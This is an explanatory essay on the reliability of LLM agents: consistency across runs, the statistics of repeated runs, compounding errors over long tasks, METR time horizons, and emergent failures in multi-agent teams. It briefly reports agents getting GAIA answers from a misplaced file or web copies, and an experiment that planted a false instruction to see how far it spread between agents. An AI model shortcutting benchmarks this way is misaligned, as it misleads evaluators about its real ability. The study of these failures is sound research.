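Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, for most models, setting aside low-confidence runs worked no better than setting aside random runs. The most accurate agent on the dashboard is 80% accurate but has a discrimination score of only 0.54. A shop that plans to send doubtful cases to a clerk needs discrimination more than calibration, so weak discrimination is probably the study's most discouraging result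 for anyone who wants to automate part of a job.

To measure safety, the team had GPT-4o search the records of the runs for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check. Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and the worst as 1. The team leaves this score out of the overall average, but it is itself an average and can hide rare but severe violations. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits the worst kind in 1%.

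### Whether agents take the same steps

Two runs can reach the same result through different steps. This matters to an auditor who must confirm that the agent checked a customer's identity before paying them, and to a developer who must undo a half-finished job.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this trajectory consistency by comparing how often each type of action occurs and the order in which actions occur. To compare order, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, then divide by the length of the longer list. Suppose the lamp agent looks up the order, pays the refund and sends the email in one run, but emails before it pays in the next. The runs score 1 for mix because they contain the same actions. Turning one list into the other takes two substitutions in three steps, so they score 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, for order. On the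 dashboard, agents score 0.77 to 0.90 for mix and 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Computing use also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to budget.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* applied the same measure of order to shorter tasks. Its author, Abel Yagubyan, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request. The average score was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. Agents typically chose the same tools but varied the search terms, date formats or wording of messages. The final text was identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

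Consistent tool order was also associated with success. When order consistency was 0.90 or higher, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% otherwise. Agreement between tool arguments did not predict success. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless and that a monitor could use tool order to spot unreliable runs without knowing the right answer.

The conclusion about arguments should not be extended to payments. Searches for "Alice" and "alice" may find the same contact, but refunding $800 instead of $80 is a harmful error. The link between order and success also comes partly from the scoring method. A run counted as correct only if it used all the required tools, so runs that left one out would lower both numbers. The models are also old by now, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025.

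Runs usually diverge early. In Yagubyan's tests, 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps. Bjarnason and colleagues, who studied coding agents, found that pairs of runs by one model typically differed by the fifth token at temperature 1 and by the 56th at temperature 0. Two attempts at temperature 0 to change the same piece of the Django web framework matched for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and completed the task.

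### How many runs a comparison needs

If results vary this much, a small difference between two agents' scores may be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues whose solutions automated tests can check. They ran each of 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories. The overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the combination, so a two-point improvement measured in a single run may be due to chance. Scores varied even at temperature zero.

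The number of runs needed for each agent follows from a standard formula:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the difference the developer wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the benchmark score from run to run. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The median σ in these experiments was 1.5 points, so each agent needs 36 runs to detect a one-point difference, nine for a two-point difference, and one for a ten-point difference.

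These figures are for a benchmark with 500 tasks, and agent A's score would vary more on a smaller one. On 26 tasks, the size of the cleaned-up τ-bench, its standard deviation would be 5.9 points. Distinguishing agent A from a similar agent two points better would take about 136 runs of each. Agent B's score on those tasks would never change, so one run would measure it exactly.

Repeating the same tasks does not, however, show how an agent will do on new ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) separate the two sources of uncertainty in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average score, treated as an estimate for all the tasks the agent might face, is

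(τ² + v / N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the success probability between tasks and v is the average of p(1 − p) within tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. For agent A, all the uncertainty is in that term, so on 26 tasks five runs cut its standard error from 5.9 points to 2.6. For agent B it is all in the first term, and the standard error stays at 5.9 points however often the shop repeats the test. The only way to learn more about agent B is to test more requests. Milletarì and Kundu add that the formula assumes the tasks are a random sample. If the shop's test set contains no gift cards, no number of runs will reveal that the agent can't handle them.

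An average can also hide changes on individual tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks whose original results a benchmark had recorded. Tasks that had originally passed tended to do worse when repeated, and tasks that had failed tended to do better, so the average barely changed. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once in the repeats, only 12 passed every time.

### Objections to a separate reliability score

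The objection that capable models will be reliable anyway is partly true of outcome consistency, because a high success rate guarantees a high minimum. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.64 (agent A's score) at 90% success and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability dimensions as independent of capability, but outcome consistency depends on capability when accuracy is high.

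There is also some evidence that stronger models are more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the causes of software failures, with three runs per case. Switching from a weaker model to a stronger one mostly improved consistency. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

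Current leading models still perform inconsistently on harder tasks. In *ChiProgramBench*, GPT-6 Astra's scores in two identical trials differed by an average of 15.4 percentage points per task, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 16.0. When the researchers gave the agents guidance about the circuit's function, the gaps fell to 11.0 and 7.1 points. These results support the Princeton team's reply that perfect accuracy is still a long way off.

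In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents working unsupervised on high-stakes tasks need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern. For a shop with 1,000 requests a week, 99% accuracy means ten errors a week, while 99.999% means about one every two years. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, although a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They call their findings tentative. A stronger reason to score reliability separately from accuracy is that accuracy does not measure how severe the errors are.

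Consistency can be unwelcome outside brainstorming too. A coding agent that always follows the same sequence of steps is easier to audit but may adapt badly when a step fails. Some training that helps models find new strategies also depends on variation. Removing variation can also lower accuracy. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered the temperature of one coding model, DeepSWE-preview, from 1 to zero, its average score with one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. The Princeton team replies that users can change the weight of each measure or leave it out. This is reasonable for a company choosing an agent for one job, but a single public ranking is less meaningful when its order depends on weights that readers may not share.

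The ranking also rests on two benchmarks, each run with one harness. On the dashboard, Princeton's *Agent*, GPT-5.5 has a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so the average describes neither very well. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a badly placed file or copies on the web, and has since blocked those routes. As of late November 2026, the dashboard had no model released after mid-2026. The choice of harness may matter as much as the choice of model. In the coding experiments, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the issues with one harness and 34.9% with the other.

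## Errors over long runs

The scores so far treat a run, which consists of steps, as a single attempt that succeeds or fails. An agent that rarely makes a mistake on one step may still fail most jobs that take a hundred steps. The lamp refund took four queries to the model, but matching a month of the shop's refunds to the bank statement and correcting the accounts might take several hundred.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers related to long tasks. It defines a task's horizon as the number of consecutive decisions or actions the task requires, and leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long horizons.

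### The compounding argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The run succeeds only if every step is right.
2. The agent gets each step right with the same probability, p.
3. Errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another.
4. Nothing repairs a mistake once the agent has made it.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing N steps is p^N. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a four-step refund 96% of the time but a 100-step job only 37% of the time. Its chance of success falls below 80% at 23 steps and below 50% at 69.

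To find how many steps H an agent can take while still succeeding with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

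This arithmetic also means that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer jobs feasible, though people usually cite it as a reason for pessimism about agents. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of short questions but makes the feasible job ten times longer. They present the premises as simplifications, and their own experiments contradict at least one of them.

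### Results below and above the prediction

Some agents do worse than the formula predicts. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If a task of 30 to 120 minutes is like four short tasks in a row, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%. It completed 22.2% of these longer tasks. The researchers attribute the gap to correlated errors, because an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to stick to it.

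This case isn't typical of the study. Eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts, including a Mistral model that completed 62.6% of the long tasks against a predicted 30%. The factor of four is also a rough guess, because human working time doesn't reliably indicate how many steps an agent will take. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The average share of the work that agents completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

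Correlation is also an odd explanation for a success rate below p^N, because clustering a given number of errors raises the rate. Suppose 100 runs of ten steps contain 100 errors in total. If the errors fall at random, about 35 of the runs have none. If they cluster, so that ten runs go wrong at every step, the other 90 runs have none. A result below p^N needs some other cause, such as harder steps in the longer tasks. In the study, the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing even the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign of correlated errors, but it could equally mean that the long tasks are harder from the start.

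A cleaner test gave a result well above the prediction. For *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) built 13 simulated online services, each with its own series of connected subtasks. They work at Postman, which makes software for developers who connect programs to one another. Each task starts with a failed request, perhaps caused by an expired login token, and the agent has to fix the problem, finish the job and report a result. The team tested the subtasks both singly and in chains of up to 20, so it could measure p directly.

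GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so the formula predicts that it should complete 35% of the 20-part chains, but it completed 72.7%. That figure comes from only eleven services, so its 90% confidence interval is wide (45.5% to 90.9%), but the whole interval lies above the prediction. The team then combined the results for all 19 models, leaving out two services whose 20-part chains no model completed. The models completed 74.4% of the remaining 20-part chains, compared with a predicted 41.4%. For two-part chains, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%.

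Part of the gap comes from the grading, which breaks the first premise. A chain's grade depends only on its last subtask and the earlier results that subtask needs, and the chains contain few such dependencies. The median successful run of a 20-part chain used 14 tool calls, so some parts evidently didn't have to be done. GPT-5.5's score is roughly what the formula would predict for a six-part chain.

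The third premise probably fails too. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model that handles the early parts of a service well tends to handle the later ones well, so failures cluster in certain runs. Recovery may also contribute to the gap, since the simulated services return accurate error messages that an agent can use to correct a bad request. But repairs within a subtask already count towards the 94.9%, so only repairs to earlier subtasks could widen the gap, as when an agent working on part 12 replaces a wrong record it saved in part 5.

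The risk also varied between steps. Of 219 failed runs on the 20-part chains, 169 had left the service in the correct final state and failed only because the agent's closing report was wrong or incomplete. Two services accounted for 167 of these. Fixing how agents report results for those two services would help more than a small gain in accuracy at every step.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

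The second premise is that an agent is as accurate at step 100 as at step 1. To test it, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and outputs the new total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

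Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs got longer. The team counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous stated total, so the drop was not simply the result of wrong totals carrying forward. One possible cause is that the prompt keeps getting longer. Another is what Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its prompt contains its own earlier ones. Language models learn largely by predicting how a text continues, so after a text full of errors they may predict another error.

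To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of errors in it, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The length of the history stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from its content. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors, so length alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models coped better with length but were no less prone to self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors when the history already contains some.

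Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leading agents now generally use reasoning models, so self-conditioning of this kind may mostly affect older or cheaper ones. But reasoning may not fully protect agents. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, whereas an agent that reconciles accounts has to rely on its earlier work.

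The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. The team read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household chores resembled self-conditioning. In a typical case, the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search. The team admits that these judgments are subjective.

Agents can also fail without making any single clear mistake. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times. In 515 cases, the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. Differences in model ability or task difficulty can't explain these mixed results, because the model and task were the same.

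For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by related models, and called this list the canonical path. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number of different tools that appear in either. If the list for a refund is lookup, payment and email, and a run uses lookup, payment and web search, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher than failed ones on average.

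The difference was too small to detect in the first half of the runs and became clear only near the end. Given the earlier finding that runs usually diverge within the first two steps, this suggests that many early differences are harmless. A departure from the path was also more likely right after another one. After a call to a tool that was not on the list, the chance that the next call was also off the list was 22.7 percentage points above the baseline rate of 18.1%.

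Lee concludes that drifting off the path causes failure. The data also fit the reverse explanation, that an agent already in trouble starts trying unusual tools. This is quite plausible because the difference appears late. Lee accepts that something unobserved could cause both the drift and the failure, and proposes an experiment that would settle the matter by steering some runs back to the path. Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the path, when they are three-quarters complete, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This calculation assumes that a restarted run would follow the path as closely as successful runs do. An agent that has already sent payments would also need some way to avoid sending them again after a restart.

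### Error rate and recovery rate

The fourth premise, that nothing repairs a mistake, matters most in long runs. A simple model shows why. At any moment, a run is either on track or off track. At each step, an on-track run goes off track with probability e, the error rate (which reliability engineers call a hazard), and an off-track run gets back on track with probability r, the recovery rate. A run succeeds if it ends on track.

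After each step, the runs on track are those that were on track and made no error, plus those that were off track and recovered. If every run starts on track, the share on track after N steps is

r / (e + r) + [e / (e + r)] × (1 − e − r)^N

When r is zero, this reduces to (1 − e)^N, the original formula with p = 1 − e. When r is above zero, the second term approaches zero as N grows, and the success rate levels off at r / (e + r). For an agent that makes an error on 1% of steps, the table compares halving the error rate with giving the agent some ability to recover.

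| Steps | 1% errors, no recovery | 0.5% errors, no recovery | 1% errors, 1% recovery | 1% errors, 10% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.8% | 90.5% | 83.4% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 56.6% | 90.9% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 50.0% | 90.9% |

Over 20 steps, halving the error rate helps about as much as giving the agent a 10% chance of recovering from an error at each step. Over 500 steps, the agent with half the error rate nearly always fails, while the agent that can recover succeeds nine times out of ten, even though it takes ten steps on average to correct each mistake. Without recovery, any error rate above zero makes almost every run fail if it goes on long enough. If an agent can recover, its long-run success rate depends only on the ratio of the recovery rate to the error rate, so doubling the first helps as much as halving the second.

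Self-conditioning and drift can be modeled as changes in the two rates. If an agent's mistakes make it more likely to stick with a wrong idea, so that r falls from 10% to 2%, the long-run success rate drops from 91% to 67%. Clearing old mistakes out of the prompt should have the opposite effect. When Sinha and colleagues showed a model only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. This works for a running total because the last answer contains everything the model needs, but an agent that lost its record of which refunds it had already paid would make new errors.

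Telling an agent to check its work is a less dependable way to raise r. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total on every turn, one model family did better at first but then filled its context window sooner and got worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Retrying a failed call does not mean the agent has recovered. Lee found that agents retried the same tool after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs.

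The model's assumption that every mistake can be corrected is optimistic. If one error in ten is permanent, such as an unrecoverable payment to the wrong person, an agent with a 1% error rate makes a permanent error about once in 1,000 steps. Nearly 40% of 500-step runs would then contain at least one, even if the agent fixed all its other errors. The recovery rate is also zero for mistakes that nobody notices, and when several agents work together, one can build on another's unnoticed mistake.

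### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time instead of steps to measure the length of tasks that agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the form that METR gives in a technical note, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is equivalent to

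1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate s is h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β).

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR wants tasks that can't easily be divided into independent pieces, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task.

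GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, and Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* put the top of the chart at 16 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

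The recent figures are very uncertain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained that could establish its upper limit. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts the 12-hour estimate to about seven. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human task times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly changed how fast they double.

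METR has since added harder tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

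The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is another way to check the compounding argument. If every minute of a task carried the same risk of error and the agent never fixed its errors, the 80% horizon would always be 32% of the 50% horizon. That would be 44 minutes for GPT-5 and nearly four hours for Opus 4.6, both well above METR's estimates. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

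The shape of METR's curve also exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. METR tried counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only raise Opus 4.6's measured success rate, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that their difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for a model than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

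Marcus objects that a 50% success rate does not show whether agents perform reliably, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. Such tasks are hard to design and to time people on, and a few broken ones could change the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects 99% horizons to do the same. That is a reasonable guess about the trend, but the current 99% horizon is still unknown.

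Extrapolating from the existing figures also leaves the 99% horizon uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the compounding formula gives 1/69 of 12 hours, or about ten minutes, while METR's curve, extended to 99%, gives well under a minute. On either estimate, the tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete 99% of the time were closer in size to processing a single refund than to doing a month of accounts.

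## Emergent failures: when every part passes its own check

A job can fail even when no step in it is wrong, a case that the arithmetic of long runs leaves out. Suppose the lamp shop has one agent for email and another for live chat, and the owner of the broken lamp writes to both. Each agent looks up the order, finds no refund on it and issues one for $80. The shop has now refunded $160 for an $80 lamp, even though both agents followed their instructions.

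A failure is emergent if every step or component meets its own specification but the system as a whole does not. Testing the parts separately can't rule this out. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

### A test for emergence

The definition is useful only if two engineers would classify the same failure in the same way. They could proceed as follows:

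1. Before looking at the failed run, write down what each part must do with the input it receives, and what the whole system must achieve.
2. Go through the trajectory and compare each part's output with that part's specification, given only the input it actually had.
3. Compare the final outcome with the specification for the whole system.

A failure is emergent when the outcome is wrong even though every part passes its own check. If any part fails its check, the run contains a component error, however far the effects spread.

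The order matters because an engineer who already knows about the double refund could add "never refund an order that another agent is refunding" to the chat agent's duties and then blame the chat agent. A fair specification can't demand more than the agent's input allows. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) states this limit as a theorem. An agent can guarantee a correct action only if at least one action is correct in every situation that would produce the same prompt. If k situations produce the same prompt and each needs a different action, no strategy can guarantee a success rate above 1/k.

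The chat agent's prompt is the same whether or not the email agent is about to pay, so the chat agent can't determine whether a refund is right. Passing the case to a human would be acceptable either way, but an agent that did this whenever another agent might be handling the same case would escalate nearly everything.

Better reasoning doesn't make up for a missing fact. Heng gave a model 40 tasks in which it had to work out the current value of a shared setting from a log of changes. The model solved all 40 when the log included the last change. When that change was hidden, three different histories produced the same log, so guessing would get about 13 right. The model got between 12 and 17. Longer reasoning, reviewers and voting made no significant difference, but adding one sentence that stated the hidden change brought the score back to 40.

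### Applying the test

Suppose a shop's returns policy allows 30 days, and a planning agent has that policy in its prompt but writes a plan that assumes 60. A worker agent then correctly follows the plan and refunds a 45-day-old order. This is a component error, because the planner contradicted its own input. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak that shows how much such errors matter. In a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed first plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the mistakes they received.

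The classification changes if the planner's message is correct but the worker interprets it differently. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 guide, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of danger but can't yet carry a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout. If nobody had told the second agent to confirm such reports, both agents met their specifications, so the failure is emergent.

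The double refund is also emergent if each agent checked for earlier refunds as instructed. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on timing. Heng treats such cases as a shared budget that nobody is responsible for. If two agents share a budget of 10 and neither has spent anything, each can validly spend 6, but together they spend 12. In the lamp order, the shared budget is $80.

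Heng also tested a team of three agents that were allowed 20 commands in total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs. When the prompt displayed the running total, the team still exceeded it in four of five. When the harness kept the count and refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20. Five runs of one task give only a rough idea of the rates. The four failures with the total displayed also look more like component errors than emergent ones, since an agent whose prompt shows 20 out of 20 has the information it needs to obey the limit.

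When a reviewer approves a refund because others did, the approval is a component error if the reviewer was instructed to check the order itself. If it was instructed to approve whenever two others had, it followed its instructions and the approval rule is at fault.

The hardest case is a group of reviewers who all check properly but make the same mistakes. Say the shop requires each of three reviewers to catch 90% of wrong refunds, and tests confirm that they do. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of wrong refunds get past all three, but if they always miss the same ones, 10% do. Each reviewer has then made an error on every wrong refund that gets through, but still meets its 90% target overall, while the system misses a hundred times as many as the shop expected. The system's failure is emergent because the overlap doesn't show up in any reviewer's individual score.

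Comparing the parts in pairs doesn't always help either. Suppose one agent concludes that the email and chat records belong to the same customer, another that the chat and phone records do, and a third that the email and phone records belong to different people. Any two of these conclusions are compatible, but the three can't all be true. In Heng's tests, agents that merged catalogues of concepts left hidden conflicts of this kind in 9 of 40 tasks. A pairwise check flagged none of them, while a check of the whole network removed all nine. According to an older theorem from database research, pairwise checks are enough when the overlaps between the parts form a tree, as in a chain of agents or a hub that holds all the shared information, but may miss a conflict when the overlaps form a loop.

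Even two parts can conflict if nobody compares their outputs. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes a case in which one model gave a statement an 84% probability and another gave its negation 89%. Either estimate could be reasonable alone, but a system that uses both has probabilities that add up to 173% instead of 100%.

### The MAST taxonomy

The first large catalogue of failures in teams of agents was the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection contains 1,642 traces. MAST sorts the failures into 14 modes under three headings. System design includes disobeying the task description and repeating a step. Misalignment between agents includes withholding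 information, ignoring another agent's input and guessing instead of asking. Task verification includes stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

Under the test above, many of these modes are component errors, because an agent that disobeys its task description or approves a wrong result has failed its own specification. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) attributes 79% of MAST's failures to specification and coordination rather than to limits of the underlying model. That division is doubtful, since the 79% includes disobedience, and a better model might have obeyed.

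MAST describes frameworks and models that are now old, but later researchers still use its categories. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to its own agents and found that approving a bad result best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

The teams studied in MAST also shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each keep their own private records. These teams can't fail in some of the ways MAST lists, such as losing the shared conversation history, but they do fail in ways it doesn't list. For example, a team may never discover that one of its members has the capability it needs, even if every agent does its own job properly.

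### How one error spreads through a team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far a single error spreads through teams of three or four agents, using six popular frameworks. Two frameworks arranged the agents in a chain, two around a central manager, and two in a group conversation that every agent could read. The researchers gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted the agents whose output repeated the notice or relied on it.

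In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. The teams' reviewers didn't reliably stop the error. In the two frameworks with a manager, an error planted with the manager reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

These figures probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent is supposed to follow. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final result, although it did in 46.7% of one framework's runs on mathematics problems. The spread is also not emergent in the strict sense, because it starts with a false statement. But how far that statement spreads depends on which agents read each other's messages,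 and a test of one agent can't measure that.

Xie and colleagues model the spread much as epidemiologists model a disease:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

Here s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. The transmission rate β is the chance that a message from an agent with the error passes it on to a reader. The value of a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 if not. The product over all j is the chance that none of the messages agent i reads passes on the error, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one does.

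Early on, when few agents have the error, the bracket is roughly β times the sum of a_ij s_j(t). The error then grows from round to round if

β ρ(A) > δ

where A is the table of all the a_ij values and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue in absolute size, a measure of how densely the agents are connected. In words, an error spreads if agents pass it on faster than they drop it.

Suppose three of the shop's agents all read one another's messages, so ρ(A) is 2. If each message has a 20% chance of passing on a false claim, the left side is 0.4. The claim spreads if agents drop it 10% of the time and dies out if they drop it 50% of the time. With five such agents, ρ(A) is 4, so the claim spreads unless they drop it at least 80% of the time. Adding agents to a group conversation therefore makes an error harder to contain unless the new agents also make corrections more likely.

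The threshold doesn't work for a one-way chain. If messages never come back to an earlier agent, ρ(A) is zero, and the formula predicts that no error will grow. Yet in the experiments, errors passed down the chains almost without loss. In a separate calibration test with five agents, a meaningless codeword reached 92% of the agents in a chain. The formula describes growth through repeated exposure, but an error needs only one successful transmission at each link to move down a chain. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

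### Teams that lose a correct answer

Planting an error doesn't show what goes wrong when agents make their own mistakes. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates in which several agents answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. The questions came from eight datasets covering medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, and the agents used open-weight models of various sizes. Of these debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round.

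A language model summarised each failed debate and gave it every label that applied. Three people also labelled each of 200 debates, and the model's labels matched theirs fairly closely. Failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and problems in reaching agreement in 83.4%. The 94.9% figure is less striking than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered.

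Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. But agents kept to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. The difference between the two groups therefore lay in what happened after the initial mistakes.

Debates tended to preserve the majority's initial answer. When that answer was wrong, the group corrected itself about a third of the time. Agents who started with the correct answer failed to win over the others in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and correct minority answers were lost more often. Access to a search tool helped much more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

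The loss of a correct answer can be emergent. An agent told to consider its colleagues' answers often has good reason to move towards the majority, because several agents who worked independently are more likely to be right than one. Each agent can follow this policy properly while the group discards the correct answer. The chat agent in the double refund lacked the information it needed, whereas this group had the information and lost it because of how it combined answers. Pitre and colleagues studied discussions, but not teams that work through shared files and tools, where other problems may matter more.

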